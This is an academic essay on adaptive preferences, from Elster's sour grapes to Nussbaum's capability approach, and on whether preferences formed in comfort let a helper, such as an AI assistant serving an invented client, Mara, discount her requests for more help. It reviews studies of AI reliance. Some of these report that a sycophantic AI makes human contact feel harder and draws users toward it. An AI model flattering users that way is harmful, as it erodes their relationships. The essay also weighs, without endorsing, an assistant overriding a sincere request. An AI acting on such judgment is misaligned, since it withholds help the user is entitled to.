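# Adaptive preferences formed in comfort, and whether they justify discounting requests for help

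## The argument about adaptive preferences and its extension to comfort

An adaptive preference is one that a person's circumstances and past options have shaped in a way that seems to make it a poor guide to her good. In the 1980s, philosophers and economists used the idea to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are. Their standard cases are people who have little and have come to want little. A few more recent writers have considered people who live in abundance, or who have had others do things for them for years, and who may have come to want too much. If a poor woman's contentment does not settle what others owe her, a comfortable woman's request for help may not settle it either, and her helper might then give the request less weight. Whether the argument carries over from poverty to comfort depends on several psychological and ethical claims.

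### How deprivation shapes what people want

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) is named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the fable to challenge utilitarians, who hold that the best policy is the one that satisfies people's wants most fully overall. If somebody kept the grapes from the fox for good, a utilitarian would say he loses nothing, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never have them, and it is hard to see how a preference can justify the exclusion that produced it.

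Elster defined adaptive preferences fairly narrowly. The fox must first want the grapes and then lose the desire without noticing, because losing it relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A fox who learned from experience that he disliked grapes would not count, nor would one who deliberately trained himself out of wanting them. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' edition of *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster's concept refers only to a process, so it does not depend on whether grapes are good for foxes.

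In *The Standard of Living*, lectures he gave at Cambridge in 1985, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen described a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen asked whether anyone could believe that this man is doing well. He thought that asking people what they desire does not help much either, because people at the bottom lose the courage to desire things that others routinely expect. They cope by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". A woman who does not ask for a doctor may value her health as much as anyone but have no hope of seeing one.

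In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of *Women and Human Development*, Martha Nussbaum retells one of Sen's examples. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, a public health institute surveyed an area near Calcutta, and its sample included many widows and widowers. Among the widowers, 45.6 per cent ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considers the more subjective word. Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. The inference that the widows underreported poor health rests on that general fact, since Nussbaum cites no medical examination of the same women. The figures are therefore better evidence of a gap between the two groups' reports than of how far any one widow misjudged her health. Unlike the fox, a widow who has never expected good health has no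 earlier desire to give up, but Sen counts this kind of lifelong habituation as adaptation too.

Nussbaum adds examples of women she met in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for lower pay, with no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't complain about any of this because she saw it as the way things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their surroundings as unhealthy. Afterwards they pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When the talk turned to what had changed most, they said almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now."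 They would not choose to go back, and Nussbaum counts that in the programme's favour.

She does not regard every such adjustment as a loss. Children who want to fly like birds drop the wish and are probably better off for it, and Nussbaum once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Giving up such hopes looks much like what the fox did. She thinks the kiln and the village are different because the women had stopped wanting, or had never wanted, fair pay, adequate food and clean water, which people have a right to. (Serene Khader, whose definition Robeyns quotes, likewise counts as adaptive only preferences that conflict with basic flourishing.) To separate the women from the would-be opera singer, Nussbaum needs an account of which goods are central to a human life. She finds it in the capability approach, which Sen pioneered and she developed.

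### Capability, threshold and paternalism

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as to eat well or to plan one's own life. A functioning is what a person actually does or is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with voting. A woman with the legal right to vote still lacks the capability if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she cannot get there. Her cousin in town, who lives beside a polling station but chooses to stay at home on election day, has the capability without the functioning.

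Neither money nor contentment guarantees capabilities. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom has a higher income and eats more but is worse nourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen concludes that the standard of living depends on the lives people can lead, and that income and possessions are only means to such a life. He was writing about poverty, but his point also means that a comfortable income does not prove that someone is doing well in every respect that matters.

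A threshold is the level of basic capabilities below which a person is deprived, whatever she says she wants. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to the same book, Nussbaum sets a threshold for each central capability and says politics should aim to bring every citizen above it. A man who can sign his name but cannot read the label on his medicine is below any sensible threshold for literacy, even if he has never wished to read.

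Paternalism means replacing a person's judgment of her own good with one's own, for her sake and without her consent. A daughter who cancels her father's cigarette order without asking him, to protect his lungs, acts paternalistically. If he had asked her to cancel it, she would only be helping him.

Critics call Nussbaum's whole approach paternalistic, arguing that she has no standing to tell women in Andhra Pradesh what they ought to want. Her answer relies on the difference between capabilities and functionings. A government that follows her advice makes sure women can get clean water, schooling and work on fair terms, and then lets them decide how to use these opportunities. She also rejects the view she calls platonism, on which people's actual desires have no bearing on what is good for them. She thinks a person's reaching out for something has a certain dignity in itself and ought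 to count for something.

The original argument is that people below the threshold may be content because they have adapted to being there, in which case their contentment is poor evidence of how well they live. Lacking food, schooling or safety is also bad in itself, whether or not the person minds. So contentment does not cancel a claim to be helped. Jayamma, for example, has a claim to equal pay even though she never asked for it.

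### The same argument for people in comfort

Robeyns defines adaptation in general as a mismatch between a person's subjective assessment of her well-being and her objective situation. Two people in the same situation can assess it very differently, because one is happy with little while the other is "much more demanding". The definition covers both and does not mention poverty, but capability theorists have concentrated on people who are content with little, especially deprived people who report more well-being than their circumstances warrant.

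Sen and Nussbaum do mention the demanding person, mostly in passing. Sen imagined an able-bodied man who is very hard to please as an objection to utilitarianism, which would require giving him resources that a more cheerful disabled person needs more. He also contrasted the disciplined desires of the destitute with the demanding desires of people who are better off. Nussbaum devotes one sentence to privileged people, saying that they get used to being pampered and may feel unusually discontented once the person who pampered them is gone. A little later she credits John Stuart Mill with noticing that feudal lords got used to being superior just as their vassals got used to being inferior.

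In *Autonomy-Based Reasons for Limitarianism*, Danielle Zwarthoed (2023) argues that the link between poverty and adaptive preferences is contingent, and that extreme wealth may produce them as well. A rich person may come to rank a modest way of life far below her own without ever having considered why, though she would have ranked it quite differently had she not grown used to affluence. Zwarthoed presents this as a conjecture. She wants partly to correct an imbalance, since people who readily doubt the autonomy of the poor seldom doubt that of the rich. To change how wealth is distributed, she proposes a tax of 100 per cent above some ceiling. She does not discuss how an individual helper should treat a rich person's requests.

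An invented case illustrates that question. Mara has a secure income, and for ten years an AI assistant has written her letters and managed her money. She now asks it to make her decisions about friends and family too, such as which invitations to accept, whether to visit her brother, and when to end a quarrel. She is not ill, nobody is pressing her, and she means what she asks. A human secretary would face much the same question.

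Her wish may be a comfort-formed preference, which is a preference for more help or less effort, shaped by a long period of abundance or of being helped. But she might always have disliked such decisions, or she might just be short of time this year. The argument for giving her request less weight runs as follows.

1. Preferences formed in conditions that stunt a person are poor guides to her good.
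2. Long abundance and passivity can stunt a person.
3. Some requests for more help arise in this way.
4. A helper may give less weight to poor guides.

Conclusion: a helper may give such requests less weight.

Premise 1 generalizes Sen and Nussbaum's claim by replacing "deprivation" with "conditions that stunt a person", which leaves open whether the conditions have to be poor ones. Stunting a person here means keeping her abilities from developing or letting them wither. Mill, whom Nussbaum quotes on this, held that mental powers, like physical ones, develop only through use.

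Premise 2 applies the same thought to comfort. Zwarthoed gives the example of long-term planning. Someone who cannot run out of money has no need to plan how to get it, and may never learn to. For ten years Mara has not had to draft an awkward letter or choose between two expenses. The premise requires only that such a life *can* stunt someone, so it can be true even if many people thrive on a secure income and good staff.

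Premise 3 concerns where requests come from, and two recent papers on AI express versions of it. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) sets out a theoretical model of people who hand their thinking over to AI systems. The model predicts that they will find it harder over time to manage alone and, in advanced cases, will experience their dependence "not as a deficit but as a preference", but it does not establish that this has happened to anyone. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) directly connects the worry to Sen and Nussbaum. On this account, an AI system that acts for someone may carry out the objective she states while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it, and satisfying a preference that the system induced is not the same as helping her to flourish.

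Premise 4 is the ethical step. It grants a permission but imposes no duty, so a helper who did what Mara asked would not violate it. Nussbaum was asking which preferences a state should build its basic principles on, whereas premise 4 applies to an assistant who has to answer one person's request today.

The words "can" in premise 2 and "some" in premise 3 limit the conclusion to requests that arose from stunting conditions, and the four premises give no way to identify them. To apply the conclusion to Mara, the assistant would need a further premise about her, which her income and the ten years do not establish. If her request did arise from stunting conditions, the conclusion allows the assistant to treat it as less than decisive. For example, the assistant might suggest that she ring her brother herself before it decides anything about him.

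## How comfort and being helped change what people ask for

In the *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined early people who lived simply and used their spare time to acquire conveniences their parents had never known. He thought these conveniences softened their bodies and minds. He also thought that habit took away most of the pleasure of the conveniences and turned them into needs, so that people were unhappy to lose them even though owning them had not made them happy.

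Rousseau's story combines three changes that can happen separately. A person's standards may rise with what she has, until what once seemed generous is the least she will accept. Her skill may fade because she no longer practises. Effort may also feel worse once help is available, even at tasks she can still do well. After ten years with her assistant, Mara might ask it to decide about her brother because she now expects someone else to deal with anything tiresome, because she has lost the skill of settling such matters, or because thinking them through has come to feel like a chore. Her request would sound the same in each case, but practice might bring back a lost skill while doing little about a raised standard.

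Researchers have studied satisfaction, performance and persistence far more often than they have studied what people ask for. Premise 3 of the argument is about requests, so most of the evidence bears on it only indirectly. A person can be dissatisfied with her income and ask for nothing, or get worse at fractions and not want help with them.

### Standards that rise with what people have

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's happiness to drift back towards its usual level after a good or bad change. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who introduced the phrase "hedonic treadmill" in 1971, modelled the process on the way the senses get used to a steady light or noise. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that this comparison hides several different processes. One person stops noticing how warm her house is, while another still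 enjoys the warmth but rates her life no higher for it because her standard has changed. Klausen and colleagues collect eight explanations of adaptation from earlier work, and changed aspirations are only one of them. If someone else pays Mara's bills, she may ask for more help once her idea of a normal amount has risen, but she has no reason to ask for more if she has merely stopped noticing that her bills are paid.

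The longest run of evidence concerns income. In *One man's rags are another man's riches*, Burchardt (2004) used ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same people each year. She compared how satisfied people were with their finances when they had the same current income but different income histories over the previous one to nine years. She allowed for changes in family size and disability, for ethnicity and employment, and for some people's tendency to give higher scores than others.

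Burchardt found that, over the longer periods, people whose incomes had fallen were less satisfied than people whose incomes had stayed the same, while people whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. Among three people who each have £30,000 a year today, the one who used to have £40,000 will tend to be the least content, and the one who used to have £20,000 will be about as content as the one who has always had £30,000. Burchardt concludes that people adapt more to rising incomes than to falling ones.

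Burchardt's year-to-year comparisons are harder to interpret. People whose income had just fallen were less satisfied than those with steady incomes, but so were people whose income had just risen. She found the second result surprising and did not take it as firm evidence of short-term adaptation.

The long-run pattern is close to the one Rousseau described, in which gains bring little lasting pleasure and losses go on hurting. But there may be other explanations. Someone whose income has dropped may be less satisfied because she is still paying a mortgage she took on in better years, even if her standards have not changed. Burchardt also measured satisfaction with money, and a person who is used to £30,000 may be quite willing to stay there. Burchardt argues that because people adapt to rises in income, their satisfaction conceals long-term differences between them and is a flawed basis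 for judging inequality. Sen and Nussbaum had reached the same view from cases of poverty.

In the 1970s the economist Bernard van Praag and a colleague developed a more direct way to ask about standards. In their income evaluation question, people say what household income they would call bad, sufficient, good and so on. Richer respondents tend to name higher sums, which economists call "preference drift". Van Praag (2004), in *The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction*, explains that the answers yield two curves. One describes how a person values various incomes from her current position, and this valuation guides her decisions. The other describes how satisfied people are with the incomes they actually have. If standards rise with income, the two curves differ, because a pay rise looks better in advance than it feels once people are used to it. Van Praag found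 that the curve for actual incomes agreed closely with the answers to ordinary satisfaction questions such as the one in the British survey.

The drift gives some reason to think that a person's idea of how much money is enough changes with her circumstances. But someone who considers any income below £60,000 insufficient might still insist on cooking her own dinner rather than having it made for her.

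Pyrah, Galoni and Wang (2025), in *Privileged and Picky*, define pickiness by how far an option can fall from a person's ideal before she turns it down. They analyzed consumer panel data, ran a field study at a local food pantry and conducted six preregistered experiments. Feeling disadvantaged made people less picky, and feeling advantaged made them pickier. The evidence suggested that entitlement was the reason, since people who felt advantaged also felt that they deserved more. The difference appeared even when people's choices weren't limited by a lack of money or other external constraints, so greater spending power cannot fully explain it. The effect was weaker among people who do not endorse existing inequalities.

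The results on disadvantage fit Sen's view that people at the bottom lose the courage to desire more. The results on advantage are the closest evidence in this literature for the reverse process. But feeling advantaged is different from having lived in wealth for decades, and being choosy about products is different from wanting others to do more for you. Pickiness would lead Mara to send back a clumsy letter, but it might also keep her from letting an assistant help with her quarrel with her brother.

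### Help, practice and skill

Around 1980, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied how nursing-home staff responded when residents washed or dressed themselves and when they waited for help. *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980) covered six staff and the 48 patients they looked after on a single ward. Four observers recorded sequences of behaviour for an hour each morning over 11 days. *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care* (Barton, Baltes and Orzech, 1980) used a similar method with 17 staff and 36 residents.

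eCampusOntario's *Living arrangements*, a textbook chapter, summarizes the pattern from this line of research. Staff attend to dependent behaviour immediately and at best ignore independent behaviour. A resident who waits for someone to button her cardigan gets attention, and one who buttons it herself may get none. The chapter warns that this can set up a loop in which residents do less and less for themselves. It adds that staff who learn to encourage independence can help to reverse it.

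It is less clear how far such a loop runs. *On the social ecology of dependence and independence* reports observations of 40 residents for 14 days at a time on three occasions, three months apart. The residents' behaviour was highly stable across the three occasions, and was similar whether they had lived in the home for a short or a long time. If help reduced people's independence year by year, we would expect the longest-standing residents to be the most dependent. But the change may happen soon after people arrive, before an observer would catch it.

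These studies recorded what residents did, but a woman who lets an aide dress her may still be able to dress herself and may simply like the company. It is also unclear from observation how much of the dependence the staff caused, since they had good reason to help the frailest residents most. A controlled trial that Jerry Avorn and Ellen Langer published in 1982 came closer to testing ability. Nursing-home residents worked on a simple jigsaw puzzle, and those who had been helped with it later did worse than those who had only been encouraged. The trial measured performance at a small task and did not show whether the helped residents wanted more help afterwards.

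*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments that repeat the basic idea on a larger scale, with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. Some participants worked on problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, and a control group worked without it. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

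In the first experiment, participants did twelve fraction problems before the final three. The AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. Part of that gap may come from the researchers' exclusions. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a threshold that was easy to meet with an assistant supplying the answers. After all exclusions, they kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, so the control group may have lost its weakest members.

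Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment with 667 people by testing everyone on easy fractions before any help was available. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant, so that both groups lost something. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the problems and the control group 77 per cent. A third experiment used reading comprehension, with five questions before the assistant was withdrawn and three after. Among the 168 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 76 per cent of the final questions and the control group 89 per cent.

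Missed practice could explain most of the difference, since the control group had spent the session practising and many in the AI group had not. The result therefore doesn't show that these participants' skills had faded. The second experiment provides slight evidence of a further effect. About 61 per cent of the AI group said that they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. All the groups started at a similar level, but these participants' solve rate fell by 11 percentage points from the opening test to the final one, while the control group's hardly changed and the rate for people who had asked for hints rose by 5 points. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who went straight for answers may have cared less about the task from the beginning.

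A school trial by Hamsa Bastani and co-authors deliberately varied the kind of help students received. As Liu and colleagues summarize it, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked alone, and a version built to support them like a tutor reduced part of the harm. The trial again measured performance. It suggests that help need not take practice away, or at least not all of it. If Mara's assistant had spent ten years commenting on her drafts, she would have written several hundred letters by now.

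The evidence on longer use is mostly testimony. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. One, a programmer, had noticed their coding skills begin to atrophy as they wrote less code and spent more time reviewing it. Another felt they needed to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, which is closer to Mara's situation than anything in the experiments. Others described people they knew, including a parent who had asked a chatbot when the children should get up and go to bed.

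Nobody tested whether the programmer had become worse at programming. The survey also cannot show whether using chatbots made decisions harder, since people who already find decisions hard may be the ones who take them to a chatbot. But it shows that some heavy users believe they are losing abilities and carry on anyway. The 74 who felt dependent agreed especially strongly that they used chatbots to make life easier, and just as strongly that they used them to improve their abilities.

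### Effort once help is at hand

Liu and colleagues also counted how often people gave up. Participants could skip any problem, there was no penalty for wrong answers and pay did not depend on score, so the researchers treated a skip as a decision not to try. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20 per cent of the final problems and the control group 11 per cent. In the reading experiment, where any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip, the AI group skipped 8 per cent and the control group 1 per cent. In the second experiment, which had the better safeguards of the two on fractions, the rates were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In that experiment, people who had used the assistant for direct answers skipped 13 per cent, and those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent.

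Liu and colleagues suggest that this may happen because people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take less time, so five minutes of unaided work starts to seem long. Each task they hand over would lower that expectation a little further and make the next one more tempting to hand over. The researchers compare this to hedonic adaptation, and the dislike of effort would then come partly from rising standards. They also suggest that people who never work without help do not find out what they are capable of.

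They did not test either explanation, and there are simpler ones. A person with less practice may skip a problem because it is harder for her. Someone who has just lost a useful assistant without warning may be too annoyed to bother. Participants also had no way to ask for help on the final problems, so the experiments measured only whether they gave up. In ordinary life, Mara can ask for help instead of giving up.

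In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) examined whether effort leads people to want help. They used the AI model GPT-5 to generate 16 email scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of composing a reply, the importance of the sender and the type of message. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work saw pairs of scenarios and chose the one for which they would rather have an AI draft, making 750 choices in all. Effort was the only feature that reliably predicted their choices, and urgency had almost no effect.

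Participants' explanations differed from their choices. They ranked urgency slightly ahead of effort among the four features, and in written reflections at the end 66 per cent mentioned urgency and 32 per cent mentioned effort. So when Mara says she is too busy to decide about her brother, she may be sincere but wrong about why she wants help. The study is small, the emails were imaginary, and a rule based on the choices predicted preferences only a little better than one based on the rankings (61.3 per cent of cases against 57.7). It also provides no evidence about change over time, so people may have preferred help with laborious emails long before they had any help.

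Mara's request concerns other people, which involves a different kind of effort. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment in which 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a neutral AI or a sycophantic one, meaning one that keeps affirming the user's views. They then imagined raising the same situation with a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the situation through enough. The differences were small, at about 0.18 and 0.26 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). This is the most direct evidence that a certain kind of help makes something else feel like more work. However, it measures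 what people expected after one conversation, and nobody checked whether talking to the friend, partner or relative turned out to be difficult.

### Choosing the helper again

Ibrahim and colleagues followed this up with a three-week study of 1,364 people. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. During the study, they also reported how inclined they were to seek advice from the AI and from people close to them.

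People generally remained more inclined to turn to friends and family than to the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Participants who used the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 against 5.70), although the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. They seem to have judged the same sort of company a little more harshly, perhaps because an AI that always agreed with them had raised their standard for feeling understood. It may also have turned them against the people they were complaining about, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants did not blame the other person more after a single conversation.

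Since both groups had an AI to talk to, the comparison isolates the effect of constant affirmation. An assistant that writes good letters and gives Mara an honest opinion of them might not have this effect. The topics also came from a list the researchers had chosen because the user's plan was questionable, and uncritical agreement is most likely to matter in such cases.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Even among participants who had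 initially preferred a person, those assigned an AI were more likely to choose an AI for next time than those assigned a person.

Most of the gap between the two percentages arose because talking to a stranger drew people towards human beings, rather than because five minutes with an AI made them want more AI. Of the 529 people who talked to an AI, about 68 per cent had already chosen it beforehand, and their overall preference barely moved. Of the 415 who talked to a stranger, about 62 per cent had at first chosen the AI, and that share fell to 45.5 per cent. If the same is true of Mara, an afternoon with her brother would affect her preferences at least as much as another month with her assistant.

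The participants who did come to prefer the AI may just have learned that it was better than they thought. After the conversation, participants rated its emotional support about a point higher than they had expected to, and those who had first wanted a person came to rate it as highly as the others had at the start. Elster did not count preferences learned from experience as adaptive, and a person who tries an AI and likes it has at least some evidence for her new preference.

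Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of whether preferences shift over a longer period. The 981 participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. At the start and end, they said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a person, and they could choose both. The share choosing an AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent.

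The researchers had also assigned the topics at random, and the topic made a large difference. The share choosing an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among people who discussed personal matters, and from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those who could talk about anything. It barely changed among those who kept to impersonal topics, going from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent.

Mara's assistant began with her letters and her money, and the question is whether that kind of help leads people to want help with friends and family. In this study, a month of impersonal conversation did not have that effect. But letters can be personal, and ten years leave more time for one kind of help to turn into another. The participants were also saying whom they would talk to, and a person can tell an AI all about her brother and still decide for herself whether to visit him. The researchers did not compare these stated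 preferences with what people did in their daily lives.

### From weeks of help to decades of comfort

Burchardt's panel data give rising standards the best long-term support, but only for satisfaction with income. The experiments give good evidence that people who haven't been practising a skill perform worse immediately after help ends, but they don't establish that an old skill declines over years. It is plausible that effort itself comes to feel worse, but this claim has the least evidence. The support consists of some extra skipping and a small change in how hard people expect a conversation to be.

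None of this shows what decades of abundance would do. The sessions in Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect might build up with daily use or disappear after an afternoon's practice. The three-week and 28-day studies are longer, but still very short compared with Mara's ten years. Their participants were also ordinary internet users, most of whom had not spent their lives being waited on. Someone with money and reliable help may use the time she saves to practise something harder. If Mara has spent those hours learning the cello or running a charity, she has had plenty of experience of effort and some experience of dealing with difficult people.

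Many of the experiments also measured what happens when help stops, but nobody has taken Mara's help away. She is asking to extend it to a part of her life that she has so far managed herself. If she has been deciding about her friends and family all along, she has had ten years of practice, so lack of practice cannot be why she wants to stop. She could want to stop because her standards have risen or because she has come to dislike effort more.

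Premise 2 is credible but not established. The studies make it easier to believe that long comfort can stunt someone, but they do not include anyone whom it has stunted. Premise 3 requires only that some requests arise in this way, which is probably true. But no study here follows a person from years of help, through a lost skill or a raised standard, to a request she would not otherwise have made. The assistant would learn more about Mara's request from how she dealt with her brother before she had an assistant, and from whether she still rings him without being reminded.

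## Whether the way such wants form discredits them

Suppose ten years of help did shape Mara's request. According to Premise 1, preferences formed in conditions that stunt a person are poor guides to her good. One way to defend this premise is to find a fault in how such preferences form. A formation test assesses a preference by how it came about, not by its effect on the person's life. If Mara's request failed a good formation test, the assistant could doubt it without first deciding how she ought to live. But circumstances have shaped nearly everything anyone wants, so a useful test must also avoid discrediting most ordinary tastes.

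### Elster's test and a wish that nobody frustrated

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster condemns preferences that change unnoticed to relieve frustration, as the fox's did. This hasn't happened to Mara. She could always decide for herself whether to visit her brother, and for years she did. If she has come to dislike making such decisions, the dislike did not console her for lacking anything.

She might resemble the fox if she had badly wanted to be the one who kept her family on speaking terms, failed several times, and then concluded that family diplomacy was a waste of time. Elster's test would apply to that change, but her failures would have caused it. The assistant would only have given her something to delegate the work to.

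The test applies more readily to people who want less help. A man who wanted a secretary, could never afford one, and now thinks only lazy people have secretaries is like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes five ways in which people adjust their preferences to their circumstances. They may come to think a desire immoral, give up hope, drop a desire because it makes them unhappy, decide that what they cannot have is not worth having, or dwell on its defects until they feel distaste for it. All five lead a person to want less, or to act less on what she wants. Breakey mentions the steady growth of people's aspirations but sets it aside. The fifth way does not fit Mara, even though she may think only of her brother's tiresome side, because she could have phoned him at any time.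 Breakey is describing distaste for something out of reach, which people easily lose once they can have the thing.

One could widen Elster's test by dropping the requirement of frustration and discrediting any preference that forms "behind the back" of the person who has it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that this would discredit hunger and tiredness, since people rarely decide to want food or sleep. Mara's wish for help would fail the wider test for the same reason that her wish for lunch would.

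Elster also distinguishes preferences shaped by a blind drive from those a person shapes to fit what she wants to want. He calls the second process character planning and approves of it. Colburn doubts that wants about wants deserve this trust, and borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her reluctance to wash up seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. Similarly, Mara may want to be someone who doesn't fret about her family, but years of comfort could have produced that want too.

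Elster's test therefore applies to Mara's request only if she has experienced a disappointment. The request may still be untrustworthy without one, because Elster treated addiction and several other processes separately from sour grapes and found fault with most of them on other grounds.

### Influences that stop working once a person knows of them

Colburn shares Elster's suspicion of what happens unnoticed but narrows it. On his view, a person is autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives by that decision. An influence undermines her autonomy if it is covert, meaning it can explain her preference only while she is unaware of it. His main example, from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience leave wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste. Anyone who learned about the frames would have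 to find another reason for wanting it or disown the desire. The fox is in the same position, because he cannot go on thinking the grapes are sour once he knows he thinks so only because they are too high to reach.

A cause can be hidden without being covert. The office workers in the email study by Lai and colleagues did not realize how much their wish for an AI's help depended on the effort of replying, but telling them so would hardly make a long, awkward reply more pleasant to write.

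The assistant could apply Colburn's test to Mara by telling her that ten years of help may have made family decisions feel like more trouble than they used to. She might agree and still want the help, just as a woman can know that she misses the sea because she grew up beside it and still miss it. In that case the influence was never covert, because she can accept "I'm used to it" as the explanation for her preference and still act on it. Or Mara might say that habit has nothing to do with it and that her brother turns every visit into an argument about their mother's will, which would give the assistant a new reason to consider.

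She might also be dismayed and withdraw the request. That would be some evidence that the influence had worked only while she was unaware of it, though she could also withdraw because she felt criticized. Or she might disown the wish and still dread picking up the phone. Colburn regards such an unwanted craving as a clear threat to autonomy, and the assistant would not help her by treating it as her considered view.

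However, telling Mara cannot settle how her preference first arose. Colburn, again following Crisp, notes that a planted desire can survive disclosure. A cinema-goer who hears about the frames may reply that he likes ice cream and will have one anyway. He now wants it for his own reasons, but the frames still explain why he wanted it ten minutes earlier. If Mara stands by her request, the assistant learns that she now has reasons for it, and it needs to assess those reasons.

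Some preferences formed in comfort would fail the test. Suppose Mara's assistant always agrees with her, like the sycophantic AI in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, and she wants it to make decisions about her friends because she believes it understands her so well. She could hardly keep trusting it for that reason once she learned that it would have agreed with anything. But that preference would be a product of flattery. Ten years of honest advice and well-drafted letters might make her just as keen to hand over the decisions, without anything having to be hidden from her.

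Colburn's conclusion also falls short of premise 1. His 2011 paper connects covert influence to lost autonomy (a way of defining the problem that Khader rejects), while premise 1 concerns a person's good. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) closes this gap by proposing that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better if and only if the preference has no covert explanation. But the cinema-goer may enjoy his ice cream very much, and it seems odd to say that getting it did not make his life go better, though Colburn could answer that it satisfied his ordinary liking for sweet things. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) claims that even the earlier argument fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed in this way.

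Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, places the fault in injustice instead of secrecy. He suggests that a preference is not autonomous if unjust conditions shaped it in the appropriate way. This fits Jayamma, the underpaid worker at the brick kiln, but not Mara, whom nobody has wronged by answering her letters. Enoch describes only one important class of non-autonomous preferences, though, so Mara's could still be defective in some other way.

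### Wants that their own satisfaction creates

*The Dependence Effect* (Galbraith, 1958) contains the test of how wants form that seems to best suit wants formed in comfort. Galbraith imagined a man to whom demons give a passion each morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It makes sense to find him these goods, however odd his wants are. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase made them try harder, he might wonder whether he should reduce the number of demons instead of getting more goods.

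Galbraith thought that affluent societies were in the second position. Companies advertise to create wants for what they make, people want what their neighbours have bought, and "expectation rises with attainment". He called this the dependence effect. He allowed that a society might do well to satisfy wants with frivolous or even immoral origins, but he argued that if production creates the wants it satisfies, nobody can defend more production by appealing to their urgency. He compared economists who make this defence to a man who keeps collecting money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car.

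Mara's case is similar if earlier help produced her wish for more. Handing over her family decisions would bring relief, but without the previous ten years there might have been nothing to relieve, and in that case the relief would not be pure gain. Galbraith, however, concluded only that we can no longer assume that welfare is greater at a higher level of production, and that "it may be the same". By the same reasoning, more help may leave Mara no better off than she was, but it need not make her worse off.

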